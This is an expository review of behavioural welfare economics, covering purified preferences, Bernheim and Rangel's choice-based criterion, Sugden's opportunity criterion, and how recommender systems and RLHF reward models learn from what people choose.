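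Savage preferred the certain $500,000 in the first case and the chance of $2.5 million in the second. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, the first preference implies that 0.11 × u($500,000) is greater than 0.10 × u($2.5 million), and the second implies the opposite. Savage then redescribed both choices as lotteries with 100 numbered tickets and saw that, in each choice, the two options had different prizes on only 11 of the tickets. He decided that he preferred the $500,000 in both cases and that, by changing his second preference, he had corrected an error.

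Infante and colleagues point out that logic did not determine which preference Savage should give up. He consulted his feelings about a third version of the problem and trusted those more. An equally careful person might have given up the other preference. Savage's revised preference was certainly his own, because he reached it himself. But an economist who had only his first two answers could not have known which one he would change.

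### Can purification do without an inner agent?

Hausman replied that an economist can discover someone's purified preference without supposing that there is an agent inside them. If Joe generally cares about his health and appearance, and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges, then health and appearance matter more to him than sweets, so we can say that he would prefer the fruit.

The rejoinder *'On the Econ within'* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) fills in the details differently. In this version, Joe cares about his health but also values small pleasures and thinks there is a place in life for spontaneity. Standing in front of the mirror, he regrets having eaten the cake. But if he had been in the cafeteria without enough money for cake, he would have regretted having to eat the fruit. Asking him which of these moods reflects his true self may not help, because his answer could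 also depend on where he is when he gives it.

This answers Hausman only if Joe's regret changes with his surroundings. Some people disown a habit even while they give in to it, like a smoker who wishes she could stop as she lights a cigarette. Her wish to quit doesn't depend on when she is asked, so it is much better evidence of what she wants than regret felt once in front of a mirror. An economist could find out which case applies by asking people about their habit in several situations, including when they are tempted.

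The philosopher Lukas Beck offered a different defence in 2023. He defines purified preferences as those a person would have if their attitudes were consistent but otherwise as close as possible to their actual ones. Suppose Joe intends to stay healthy, believes that this requires taking the fruit, knows that he is free to take it, and still intends to take the cake. These attitudes conflict, and replacing the last one with an intention to take the fruit would make them consistent. Purifying Joe's preferences in this way requires only a standard of consistency, so it doesn't assume that a hidden process in his mind produces consistent preferences.

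Joe could also become consistent by giving up his intention to stay healthy, which is just as small a change. Beck suggests breaking such ties with common knowledge about what is good for people, for example, that health is usually good for them. He can do this because he treats preferences as evidence of welfare rather than as what welfare consists of.

Beck's account avoids the inner agent. But when the tie-breaker decides, the verdict comes from general beliefs about health and not from Joe, so it is harder to say that he is better off as judged by himself. The account also gives no clear answer for the Joe who values both health and spontaneity, because he can eat an occasional cake without contradicting himself.

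Fabian and Dold look for "agentic" preferences, which are stable, reasonable, autonomous and associated with well-being. People learn these preferences over time by trying to become a certain kind of person and noticing how it feels. In their example, someone who wants to be an astronaut keeps skipping the gym but loves her course in astrochemistry. If missing the gym makes her miserable, she may need to try another sport. If it doesn't bother her, she may be better suited to ground-based research. Officials would have firmer grounds for respecting the preferences that survive this process than for respecting a choice made at a cake display.

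This approach is more realistic than imagining a perfect reasoner, and it suits careers and long-standing habits well. But it offers little help with decisions that people face only once, and Fabian and Dold concede that their theory explains little about why someone prefers one brand of butter to another. People's surroundings also affect what they learn. Joe might have settled into different habits if the cafeteria had always put the fruit in front.

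Other philosophers disagree about how much of the idea to keep. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, defends the view that welfare consists in satisfying informed preferences against the objection about inner agents. *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges* rejects purified preferences as the standard for nudges, arguing that people construct their preferences when they face a choice. But it maintains that we can tell in other ways when someone is choosing badly.

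### Which corrections survive?

The case for purification is strongest when people have a clear aim and a false belief about how to achieve it. Infante and colleagues accept the example of households that buy electricity from an expensive supplier because the tariffs are confusing. The electricity is identical whichever company supplies it, so we can safely assume these households would rather pay less. The amnesiac at his toaster and the man betting on the coin are similar cases. In each case, an analyst can check people's beliefs against the facts and needs to assume little about what they want.

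Framing is much harder to correct when there is no neutral way to present the options. In a 1990 experiment, for example, the median value of a coffee mug was $7.12 to people who owned it and $3.12 to people who didn't. An analyst who thinks that people are too reluctant to part with things will say the mug is really worth $3.12 to them, while one who thinks that people don't appreciate a mug until they have it will say $7.12. The choices don't show which analyst is right. Cake and fruit raise the same problem, since one of them has to be easier to see. Bernheim and Antonio Rangel have proposed relying only on choices that don't change with the presentation, and Sugden would value people's opportunity to choose without asking what they really prefer.

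The light bulbs fall between these cases. Someone who thought that a fluorescent bulb saved $5 over its lifetime, when it saved about $40, was wrong about a fact. But the information also made people think about running costs, and they may have given those costs more weight because they had just read about them. A screen about the colour of the light might have pushed their valuations the other way. Allcott and Taubinsky asked people about the savings afterwards, but the answers varied so widely that they could not tell how much of the $2.30 came from corrected beliefs and how much from attention. The part that came from corrected beliefs is good evidence of a mistake, but the rest is evidence of one only if people should have been paying more attention to running costs, which their choices cannot establish.

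## Can policy rely on choices that contradict each other?

When someone's choices conflict, some economists try to recover the person's true preferences by working out which choices were mistakes. Another approach is to leave the conflict unresolved and use only the comparisons on which the choices agree. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, turned this idea into a welfare criterion that needs no theory of what people really prefer. On their view, choices can guide policy simply because they are choices, whether or not they reflect underlying preferences.

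### Using the choices that never vary

Bernheim and Rangel describe a choice situation by a set of options, X, and an ancillary condition, d. An ancillary condition is a feature of the situation that may affect the choice but that the analyst does not count as part of what the person gets. Examples are the order of a menu, the default option and the time of choosing. Let C(X, d) be the options that she is willing to choose from X under condition d. Then

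x P\* y when y is not in C(X, d) for any situation (X, d) in which x and y are both available.

P\* ranks x above y if a person never chooses y when she could have x. Joe takes cake or fruit, whichever is at the front of the cafeteria display. He sometimes chooses each over the other, so P\* does not rank them. But if he never takes dry crackers when he could have cake or fruit, he is better off with either than with the crackers.

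A criterion would be useless if it ranked x above y, y above z and z above x, because each of the three would then be worse than another. Bernheim and Rangel rule this out by assuming that every finite set of options occurs in at least one of the choice situations they count, and that the person always chooses something. Suppose that x P\* y, y P\* z and z P\* x, and that she must choose among all three. She cannot choose y because x is available, z because y is available, or x because z is available. So she chooses nothing, which contradicts the second assumption. The same argument works for a cycle of any length.

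The first assumption matters too. Suppose a woman takes an apple over a banana, a banana over cherries, and cherries over an apple. These three choices alone would form a cycle. But when all three fruits are on offer, she has to take one, say the apple. She has now chosen the apple when she could have had cherries, so the cherries no longer rank above it. Under P\*, the apple still ranks above the banana and the banana above the cherries, but neither the apple nor the cherries rank above the other.

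In 2016 Bernheim proved that P\* is the only criterion that meets three requirements. It must have no cycles. It must rank x above y if the person never chooses y when x is available. And it must never imply that she could have improved on an option she chose, if the analyst counts that choice. By the second requirement, any acceptable criterion includes all the rankings in P\*. It cannot add any others, because ranking x above y when she had once chosen y over x would imply that she could have improved on that choice, which the third requirement forbids. The proof will not persuade anyone who thinks that well-informed people can still choose badly, because they will reject the third requirement.

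### A task she plans to do and then skips

People with present bias, like the smoker who always hopes to stop tomorrow, give extra weight to whatever happens now. Suppose a task costs a woman 10 in effort on the day she does it and pays her B the day after, and she always multiplies the value of anything later than today by 0.6. The day before the task, both the effort and the payment are in the future, so the task is worth 0.6 × (B − 10) to her, and she plans to do it if B is more than 10. On the day of the task, only the payment is in the future, so the task is worth 0.6 × B − 10, and she does it only if B is more than about 16.7. If B is 14, the task is worth 2.4 to her when she plans it and −1.6 when the time comes, so she doesn't do it.

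If the analyst treats the time of choosing as an ancillary condition, doing the task is better for her when B is above 16.7, and skipping it is better when B is below 10. When B is between 10 and 16.7, she chooses to do the task on one day and to skip it on the next, so P\* does not rank the two options.

An analyst could remove the contradiction by making the time of choosing part of the option, so that "the task, chosen by her on Monday" and "the task, chosen by her on Tuesday" are different options. But then an official deciding for her could not use her choices as a guide, because the official can offer her only a third option, "the task, chosen by an official". Bernheim and Rangel contrast the time of choosing with a car's colour, which stays the same whoever chooses the car.

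Asking her which of her two choices should count does not help much either. She would have to answer before the day of the task, when the effort still seems remote, so she would probably favor her plan. An analyst who gave that answer priority would be assuming that people judge best in advance, which is the point in dispute.

Many economists assume this and judge welfare by the plan. Bernheim objects that people might instead think too abstractly about the future and appreciate a pleasure properly only when it is in front of them. He points out that people near death tend to regret having worked too much, and wonders whether economists who favour the long-run view are successful workaholics who think everyone should be like them. This is a fair warning against a general rule, but there may be more evidence in a particular case. If the figures of 10 and 14 measured how the effort and the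 reward would feel, total utility, which counts each day equally, would favour the task by 4, though anyone who used that argument would no longer be relying on choice.

The range from 10 to 16.7 depends on counting only two choices, each between doing the task and skipping it. Adding another temptation can make even a clear case ambiguous. Suppose B is 18, so that she would choose to do the task both the day before and on the day. Now add a party that gives her 10 on the day and a hangover that costs her 15 the next day. On the day, the party is worth 10 − 0.6 × 15 = 1 to her and the task only 0.6 × 18 − 10 = 0.8, so she would go to the party. The day before, she thinks the party is worse than doing nothing. If she can avoid it only by committing to a quiet day without the task, she will do that. She has then skipped the task when it was available, so P\* no longer ranks doing it above skipping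 it.

Bernheim and Rangel count every such sequence of decisions, which can leave a very wide range without a verdict. Suppose someone discounts everything after today by only 5 percent and could give up 10 today for a benefit in 30 days, with nothing else at stake. By their formula, the exchange is clearly bad for her if the benefit is below about 10.5, but clearly good only if it is above 46.6 (10 / 0.95³⁰). They accept that, unless the analyst excludes some choices, the criterion may be informative about short-term procrastination but not about saving for retirement.

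### What policymakers can still conclude

P\* never ranks one way of presenting the same options above another. Joe chooses from the same foods whether the fruit or the cake is in front, so neither resulting choice can be unambiguously better than the other. The cafeteria director therefore can't use P\* to decide which to put in front unless she has a reason to disregard some of his choices.

Bernheim and Rangel also prove that, if every choice counts, a competitive market with profit-maximizing firms leaves no possible change that everyone would unambiguously choose, however inconsistent customers' choices are. Familiar problems such as pollution are an exception. The result is weaker support for markets than it seems, because few changes to any outcome count as improvements under a criterion that ranks few options.

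The criterion is more useful for setting limits on what something is worth. Suppose a woman values a mug at $7.12 when she owns it and $3.12 when she doesn't, like the typical owner and non-owner in the 1990 experiment. An official can conclude that giving her a mug is worthwhile if it costs $2 and wasteful if it costs $8, without deciding which value is the real one. The criterion is inconclusive only at prices between her two values.

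Sometimes the conflict hardly affects the conclusion. Bernheim describes a study of American workplace pensions that he carried out with two colleagues. Workers tend to keep whatever contribution rate their employer has set as the default, as if changing it were extremely costly. The researchers found that the best default depends surprisingly little on whether that cost is real or a result of procrastination or inattention. Only workers who change their rate bear the cost, and they behave as if it were low, so it makes little difference whether an analyst counts it in full.

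### Excluding misunderstandings first

In Bernheim's 2016 framework, the analyst first excludes choices people made while misunderstanding their options, then applies P\* to the rest. Removing choices can only add rankings, because fewer remain that could conflict.

The first step relies on a distinction between what people want for its own sake and how they try to get it. In one of Bernheim's examples, Norma can have a red box of apples or a yellow box of pears. She has looked inside both, but she takes the yellow box because she misremembers it as containing bananas. If she would have taken the red box after another look, her choice was a mistake, and an analyst can set it aside without questioning her taste in fruit. If she opens the yellow box and says she wishes she had chosen the red one, her regret alone doesn't show that she made a mistake, because she may have changed her mind. She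 would identify a misunderstanding by saying that she forgot about the pears.

Bernheim, Ambuehl and Lusardi used this idea to test lessons in personal finance. They offered people the same investment in a simple and a complicated form. For example, the simple form might be a promise of $24 in 15 days, and the complicated form $10 growing at 6 percent a day for 15 days, which comes to about the same amount (10 × 1.06¹⁵ ≈ 24). Suppose a man would pay $15 for the simple form but only $11 for the complicated one, and he fails a test on compound interest. The analyst then has grounds to exclude his $11 valuation, and can say that he would lose up to $4 by acting on it.

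After the lesson, people understood compound interest better, and on average their valuations moved in the right direction. But their decisions were no better overall, because they had responded to the lesson's motivational message rather than its content and so changed their valuations indiscriminately. Test scores and average behaviour alone would have made the lesson look like a success.

The two steps also apply to nudges. Bernheim imagines a man who knows nothing about pensions and saves nothing, but who would save 10 percent of his income after seeing advertisements of happy retirees on cruise ships. He doesn't understand his options in either case. If an adviser explained the consequences without recommending anything, he would save 8 percent, and he would choose 10 percent over nothing if those were his only options. The best policy is therefore to give him this explanation, and if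 that costs too much, the advertisements are better than leaving him alone. This standard is more definite than Thaler and Sunstein's promise to make people better off "as judged by themselves", because it counts only the judgments people make when they understand their options.

The first step helps less with the task, because the woman knows exactly what she would give up and gain by doing it, both when she plans to do it and when she skips it. But she may not know that she will skip it. Suppose that B is 14 and, the day before, someone offers to bind her to the task for a fee of 1. She refuses because she expects to do it anyway. If she had foreseen that she would skip it, she would have accepted, since the task is worth 2.4 to her on the day of the offer. The analyst can exclude her refusal as a misunderstanding, but her choices between doing the task and skipping it still conflict.

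### Does an outside judge come back?

Somebody has to decide what counts as a misunderstanding. This is easy when a person is wrong about what is in a box, and much harder when she knows a fact but may not be thinking about it.

Bernheim criticizes a study of sales taxes on these grounds. Chetty, Looney and Kroft found that people buy less when shelf prices include the tax than when the shop adds it at the till. They treated the purchases at tax-free shelf prices as mistaken, but the shoppers they surveyed knew about the taxes. Perhaps shoppers forgot the taxes until they reached the till, which would be a misunderstanding. Or perhaps a price that includes tax makes people dwell on the money going to the government, in which case both choices are equally informed. Allcott and Taubinsky faced the same difficulty in their study of light bulbs.

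Sugden (2023), in *Does behavioural public policy correct individuals' 'biases' and 'errors'?*, argues that psychology cannot settle such cases. Many people who buy a car also buy expensive insurance for it from the dealer, but would turn down a cheaper policy later. They may be paying too much attention to insurance at the dealer's or too little afterwards. A psychologist can explain both decisions by differences in attention without knowing how much attention would be correct. Bernheim and Rangel list narrow attention as one cause of misunderstanding, so this objection applies to them too.

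Bernheim and Rangel would exclude choices that addicts make near drug-related cues, because they think the drug has damaged the brain's system for forecasting rewards, so addicts expect too much from it. But an addict who wants the next dose without expecting to like it, as Berridge describes, hasn't misunderstood anything, so his choice isn't a mistake by Bernheim's definition. In a footnote, Bernheim and Rangel make an exception for impairments that stop people from doing what they want, but to apply it, someone has to decide which of the addict's conflicting choices expresses what he wants.

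Dold and Schubert (2018), in *Toward A Behavioral Foundation of Normative Economics*, object that Bernheim and Rangel treat any departure from textbook rationality as an error. This is unfair, since P\* leaves unexplained contradictions as they are. Their objection about changing values is better. A woman who changes her moral values will start to contradict her earlier choices, and it is hard to see why values she has abandoned should still prevent a verdict. An analyst could count only her recent choices, but would then be deciding that she had really changed her mind and was not just in a passing mood.

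So the outside judge returns, but with a smaller role than in purification. He has to show evidence of which facts people misunderstood, but he need not produce a complete ranking of their preferences. Anyone who disagrees can put the excluded choices back and see whether the conclusion changes. Bernheim and Rangel accept a larger role for him where people can hardly make informed choices, as with young children or people with dementia.

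Whether economists should correct even people's mistakes about how to get what they want is also in dispute. At the end of *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics* (2021), where she otherwise defends the framework, Thoma asks why economists who defer to people who may be wrong about what is good for them shouldn't also defer to them when they are wrong about how to get it. Sunstein would instead let officials question people's aims as well, for example when those aims lead them to die early for too little in return. Bernheim's position between these two is reasonable, because most people would welcome being told what they are choosing, but few would welcome being told what to like.

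### Welfare as a summary of choice

Economists can avoid judging which choices count by claiming less about welfare. In *The Case for Mindless Economics*, Gul and Pesendorfer (2005) hold that when economists say a policy improves a person's welfare, they mean only that the person would choose its result. This definition makes no claim about how well that person's life goes. Gul and Pesendorfer think economists should use it to study institutions and leave the job of improving people's decisions to others. On this view, neither a brain scan nor a happiness survey could show that someone had chosen wrongly.

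Gul and Pesendorfer also proposed a model of temptation in 2001, in which people care about the options they turn down as well as the one they take. A dieter may prefer a restaurant that serves only salad to one that also serves pasta, even though he would order salad at both, because resisting the pasta is unpleasant. Similarly, a woman who pays to bind herself to a task may prefer a day on which she can't skip it. If so, her payment is consistent with her other choices and reveals what she prefers when she pays. But Bernheim points out that such preferences are hard to observe. For example, a dieter whose town has only one restaurant never chooses between menus.

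Gul and Pesendorfer's definition is consistent, but it gives a government no reason to adopt a policy that raises "welfare" unless the government already thinks people should get what they choose. Dold and Schubert similarly argue that economists who take a policy's goals as given and compare only the means still need some idea of welfare to say that one means is better than another.

### Opportunities instead of outcomes

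Sugden keeps the practical aim but has economists evaluate people's opportunities instead. By his opportunity criterion, a person is better off when she can still choose everything she could choose before, plus something else she might want. This holds however inconsistent her preferences are. He also addresses his advice to citizens, who each want to know what they would gain from an arrangement, rather than to a planner who wants to do them good.

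Sugden therefore objects to how the car insurance is sold, because the dealer has a temporary monopoly at the moment of sale and can charge far more than competitors do. He does not ask whether buying it is rational. He would have regulators promote competition and honest offers. He accepts that an elected government may be paternalistic if voters have given it a mandate, but he thinks economists who support paternalistic policies should admit that the policies make people better off "as judged by us".

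The criterion rests on an account of personal identity over time. Fumagalli (2022), in *Preferences versus opportunities*, quotes Sugden's definition of a responsible agent as someone who, at each moment, identifies with her own actions, "past, present, and future". On this view, a woman who plans a task on Monday and skips it on Tuesday is equally responsible for both decisions, and they are not treated as a conflict between two selves. Sugden therefore gives no value to an opportunity to restrict one's own later opportunities.

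Sugden proposed his criterion in 2004 and supported it in a 2018 book by arguing that Infante and colleagues' objection to the inner rational agent also counts against P\*. If people's choices vary with context, why should a measure of their welfare use only the choices that don't? Thoma replies that people have desires about particular features of their options, such as taste, health and cost, but often no fixed rate at which they would trade one for another. If someone chooses one snack over another in every context, her choices suggest that this snack serves her desires better however she weighs them. If her choice varies, her desires may not determine which snack is better for her. This explains why consistent choices are informative without assuming a consistent agent hidden inside her.

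Thoma's reply works well for Joe and his cake, but it is less convincing when all the observed contexts push people in the same direction. If every shop puts sweets by the till, a child's consistent choice of sweets may be due more to their placement than to the child's own preferences.

Fumagalli questions whether opportunities would guide policy any better. Sugden can compare two sets of options only if one contains the other, but many policies remove some options and add others, as when a city replaces a bus route with a tram. Counting options would not help, because ten similar cereals may offer less than bread and fruit, and it is hard to measure how different options are without asking what people prefer. Fumagalli also cites Bernheim's 2021 argument that the opportunities people have can differ from those they perceive. Sugden accepts that opportunity cannot be measured directly. Fumagalli's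 objection gives P\* little advantage, because P\* also leaves many options unranked. Thoma doubts that either approach is clearly more helpful.

Fumagalli's objection that more options can leave people worse off is more serious. Choosing takes effort, and some options are addictive. If everyone in a group can cheat, all of them can end up with less than if nobody could. Bernheim and Rangel imagine a shopper who buys strawberry jam when there is only one other flavour, whatever it is, but buys nothing when there are thirty. The larger display is better for him by Sugden's criterion. P\* does not rank the jam against buying nothing, since he has chosen each when the other was available.

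Fumagalli also points out that people often restrict their own options on purpose, for example by asking a friend to hide the biscuits. Sugden considers such cases exceptional, but they are common. His view assigns no value to these restrictions, which is a weakness because people seek them out and sometimes pay for them. Fumagalli prefers to keep informed preferences as the standard, and in 2025 he defended them as an account of welfare itself.

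### Five answers about one task

These positions lead to different conclusions about the woman whose task costs 10 and pays 14.

| Position | Is she better off doing the task? | Is it good for her to be able to bind herself the day before? |
|---|---|---|
| P\*, counting both choices | No verdict | No verdict |
| P\*, counting only her plan | Yes | Yes |
| P\*, counting only her choice on the day | No | No |
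| Gul and Pesendorfer | Only in the sense that she chooses it | Yes, if she chooses to |
| Sugden | She can decide on the day | It has no value |

More evidence about her would not necessarily produce agreement. Zhu's argument about brain measurements implies that a scan might explain why she skips the task without showing which of her two choices should count.

When both choices count, P\* ranks the task higher only if she would do it anyway, in which case no policy is needed. If a policy would change what she does on the day, her choices already conflict and P\* does not rank the options. P\* is therefore a poor guide to correcting people's behaviour, unless the analyst can first show that they have misunderstood something. It is a better guide when someone else has to decide, such as an employer who must assign tasks without waiting to see what each worker would do on the day. If the task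 pays 20, he can assign it knowing that she would have chosen it at either time, and if it pays 14, he has a good reason to ask her.

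## What does an AI system learn from what people choose?

Developers who want an AI system to benefit its users face much the same problem as economists. They can rarely observe how well a user's life goes, but they can easily record what the user chooses. Many therefore train their systems on people's choices.

### How choices become scores

A recommender is a program that selects the posts, videos or products each person sees. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarizes a workshop with people from seven major platforms. It reports that most large platforms rank items mainly by predicted engagement, meaning actions such as clicks, comments and viewing time. The recommender estimates from past behaviour how likely a user is to take each action, multiplies each estimate by a weight and adds up the results. If a click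 has a weight of 1 and a comment a weight of 5, a video with a 20 percent chance of a click and a 2 percent chance of a comment scores 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.30. It ranks above a video with a 25 percent chance of a click and no chance of a comment, which scores 0.25.

What a system learns depends on which action it tracks. In 2012 YouTube switched from maximizing clicks alone to maximizing a combination of clicks and viewing time. Clicks fell at first, but in the long run more users kept coming back. A click shows only that a title was tempting, whereas someone who watches to the end has at least seen what she chose.

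Developers of chatbots often use comparisons instead. A rater sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one. The developers then train a reward model, which gives every answer a score r, so that the scores predict the raters' picks. The usual assumption is the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

This is the logistic function of the difference between the scores, the same function that described how medical students ranked hospitals. Equal scores give a probability of 50 percent, a lead of 1 gives 73 percent and a lead of 2 gives 88 percent. If 80 of 100 raters pick A, the best-fitting lead is ln(80/20), or about 1.39. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developers then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

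The learned score is a decision utility because it is the weight that explains people's choices. The formula doesn't include how anyone felt or whether the answer helped. If raters tend to pick confident answers over correct ones, confidence will raise the score. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) describes the underlying assumption that raters judge rationally and in line with their long-term objectives.

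The scores also lack a neutral zero and easily interpreted units, both of which total utility needs. The zero is arbitrary because adding 10 to every score changes no prediction. The units are hard to interpret because they can depend on how accurately people judge. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (Song, Shahkar and colleagues, 2025) describes people who perceive each option's value with some random error and pick whichever seems best. With a common type of error, the lead in the formula becomes (v_A − v_B)/β, where v is the true value and β grows with the size of the errors. A lead of 1 could therefore come from a large difference in value judged with large errors, or a small difference judged with small errors.

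Comparisons by human raters are only part of current training. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. They found that most of the papers did not define values and used preferences as a stand-in, an approach they trace to revealed preference theory. One newer method, direct preference optimization, needs no separate reward model but still uses comparisons. Researchers are also replacing human raters with other AI models and synthetic data, and developers train systems on tasks that a computer can check, such as writing code that passes a set of tests. An AI judge still depends on the principles or examples its developers gave it, and passing the tests doesn't show that a program was worth writing.

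### The same behaviour fits opposite goals

Economists who try to purify preferences have to decide which choices were errors. Armstrong and Mindermann proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) that an observer cannot identify these errors from behaviour alone, even if the observer knows exactly what a person would do in every situation.

Let π be the person's behaviour, R her goals, and p her "planner", which is whatever process turns her goals into actions, including all her biases. An observer who knows π looks for a planner and a set of goals that fit it, so that p(R) = π. But for any goals at all, there is a planner that ignores them and produces π anyway. The behaviour therefore rules out no goals. Suppose Joe, the cafeteria customer, now takes cake every day wherever it stands. Two explanations fit equally well:

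- Joe wants cake, and he always picks what he wants most.
- Joe wants fruit, and he always picks what he wants least.

Observing another thousand lunches would not show which explanation is right, because both predict that he will choose cake every time. But an assistant would bring him cake if it accepted the first explanation and fruit if it accepted the second.

The second explanation is absurd, but preferring simpler explanations does not rule it out. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the goals and the planner. Turning Joe's goals upside down and reversing his planner adds very little to the program, so the two explanations are almost equally simple. Some useless explanations also count as simple, for example that Joe has no goals and simply behaves as he does. A realistic account would probably be longer, because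 it would have to specify how strongly each of his biases affects him. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this but do not prove it, and the measure depends somewhat on the programming language. Even so, the upside-down explanation is enough to show that simplicity alone cannot identify Joe's goals.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. The Bradley-Terry formula includes one, that people usually pick the option they value more and make errors at random. This rules out the upside-down Joe. The assumption works well if people's errors are random, but a bias shared by thousands of raters looks just like a goal. Other researchers have built particular biases, such as present bias, into their models and estimated them together with preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann also suggest using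 people's judgments of one another, because observers often agree about when someone is behaving irrationally. But they point out that these judgments vary between cultures, and even with the order of the questions.

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) questions the assumption that all choices are equally rational. Suppose we multiply the lead r_A − r_B by a number b. A choice is then modeled as a coin toss when b = 0 and as almost always right when b is large. Lowering b for a comparison that looks biased reduces its influence on the scores. This adjustment improved the learned rewards even when the detection of bias was imperfect. However, the biased comparisons still have to be identified, and here a language model did that.

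A developer can also see errors where there are none. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) considers people choosing between options they cannot compare. A woman may have no view on whether a brief answer is better than a thorough one, and pick the brief one today and the thorough one tomorrow. She is rational, but a model that assumes she ranks everything will treat her as error-prone. It will also give the two answers about the same score. That implies she would favour either one if it were slightly improved, but she may still be unable to compare them.

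### Can a system find out by intervening?

*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) models a user who repeatedly chooses among several options and learns from the results. Suppose she recognizes every success but mistakes half of all failures for successes. An option that succeeds 40 percent of the time will then seem to her to succeed 70 percent of the time (0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6). Her choices will follow exactly the same pattern as those of an unbiased user whose option really does succeed 70 percent of the time. The paper proves that no method that uses only her choices can identify which kind of user she is more reliably than guessing.

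They found a partial solution for confirmation bias, in which a user discounts bad results more heavily the more she already trusts an option. The system deliberately makes her favoured option fail many times in a row. An unbiased user gives up on it, whereas a user with a strong enough bias discounts the failures and stays. But the test can fail for biases that do not depend on what she believes. For example, a user who overlooks some successes but notices every failure will react to a run of failures just as an unbiased user would. The test also requires the system to give people bad results, which few users would welcome from an assistant.

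A less drastic approach is to ask people what they prefer. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) considers two possible worlds in which a person leaves exactly the same records but prefers different actions. Any procedure that relies on the records alone will be wrong at least half the time in one of those worlds, however long the records are. Direct and reliable statements of preference can distinguish the two worlds, as can interventions or justified assumptions about which worlds are possible. But people's statements may not be reliable, because people can also be wrong about what they want.

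### A platform that wants only to help

A platform can make harmful recommendations even if it doesn't put profit before its users. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) showed this in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, using a model of a platform that aims only to benefit its users but can observe only how long they stay.

A user views items one at a time. An item she still wants is worth v to her on average, and every item costs W in time she could have spent elsewhere. After each item, there is a probability q that she still wants more, so she wants 1/(1 − q) items on average. But each item also has a probability p of triggering an impulse to go straight on to the next. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's moreishness. Once she has had enough, she can leave only when the impulse fails to appear. She therefore sees one unwanted item with probability p, a second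 with probability p², and so on, which adds up to p/(1 − p) unwanted items on average. This gives

average items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W·p/(1 − p).

Suppose v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8, so each useful item is worth 2, the time each item takes is worth 1, and she wants five items on average. She gains a net 5 from the items she wants and loses 1 on each of the others.

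| Chance that an item triggers the impulse | Average items viewed | Average net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | +5 |
| 50% | 6 | +4 |
| 75% | 8 | +2 |
| 83.3% | 10 | 0 |
| 90% | 14 | −4 |

The last row is hypothetical, because under the paper's definitions she would not visit. She cannot control her impulses once she is on the platform, but she decides beforehand whether to open it and can foresee how the visit will go. She expects to lose 4 by visiting and nothing by staying away, so she quits, and her engagement drops to zero. As the platform makes its content more moreish, her sessions grow from five items to ten and then suddenly stop. She gains nothing from the longest sessions the platform can achieve.

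The platform could not detect this from session length alone. If it had instead improved its content so that she wanted ten items (q = 0.9) and never acted on impulse, she would also view ten items on average, but her net benefit would be +10. Engagement can be a misleading measure even when she never acts on impulse. If the platform replaces five videos worth 2 each with ten slower ones worth 1.2 each, she stays twice as long, but her net benefit falls from 5 to 2.

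Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that engagement can sometimes be a good guide. They compare the platform to a host deciding whether to refill a bowl that a guest has emptied. Refilling it is probably right if it held salad, but if it held crisps, the guest may be hoping that the host will take them away. If no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, maximizing engagement gives users nearly as much benefit as they could get.

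One of the model's two debatable assumptions is that users correctly predict how much they will gain from a visit. The evidence on affective forecasting suggests that many will not. A user who expects to gain 1 from each visit but loses 4 will keep visiting, and the platform will record 14 items each time, with no sign of the loss. People paid to leave Facebook felt slightly better without it, but most had not left on their own.

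The other assumption, which Kleinberg and colleagues adopt openly, is that the user's considered judgment, rather than her impulses, expresses her real preferences. This is the kind of normative assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann say is unavoidable, and it is open to Bernheim's objection to always favouring the long-run view. For example, someone who meant to watch one comedy sketch and watched four may have had a better evening than if she had stopped at one.

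### Return visits

If the decision to visit is more considered than the decision to keep scrolling, return visits might be better evidence of benefit than time spent. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, developed this idea at Meta. In their model, each session raises the rate at which a user comes back in two ways. The effect of impulse is short-lived, and the effect of real benefit fades slowly. A session at time s adds

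a₁b₁·e^(−b₁(t − s)) + a₂b₂·e^(−b₂(t − s))

to the user's rate of return at a later time t. Here a₁ and a₂ measure the total effects of impulse and benefit, and b₁ and b₂ are the speeds at which they fade, with b₁ greater than b₂. If b₁ is 2 per day and b₂ is 0.1 per day, only 0.2 percent of the impulse effect remains after three days, compared with 74 percent of the benefit effect. Visits that come long after a session are therefore evidence that it was useful.

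Agarwal and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, enough data on visits can separate the two effects. In simulations, recommending by estimated benefit served users much better than recommending by engagement. But the method works only if the lasting effect comes from benefit, and they did not model long-term addiction, which can also keep people coming back for years, as smoking does. *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (2024) notes that people may return to a service out of habit or compulsion, or because they have no alternative.

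Data from a real platform do not resolve this. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) compared longer and shorter sessions using nine cutoffs, from 2 to 38 minutes, and found at every cutoff that people came back sooner after the longer sessions. Saving items and exploring a subject in depth also predicted continued use better than a lot of shallow browsing did. Satisfied users would behave this way, but users with a strong habit might too.

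Economists tend to be more optimistic. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), a study of Netflix, states that increased retention should reflect greater consumer welfare. That is more plausible for a service with a monthly bill than for a free app that people open without thinking, because the bill gives them a regular reason to ask whether the service is worth the money.

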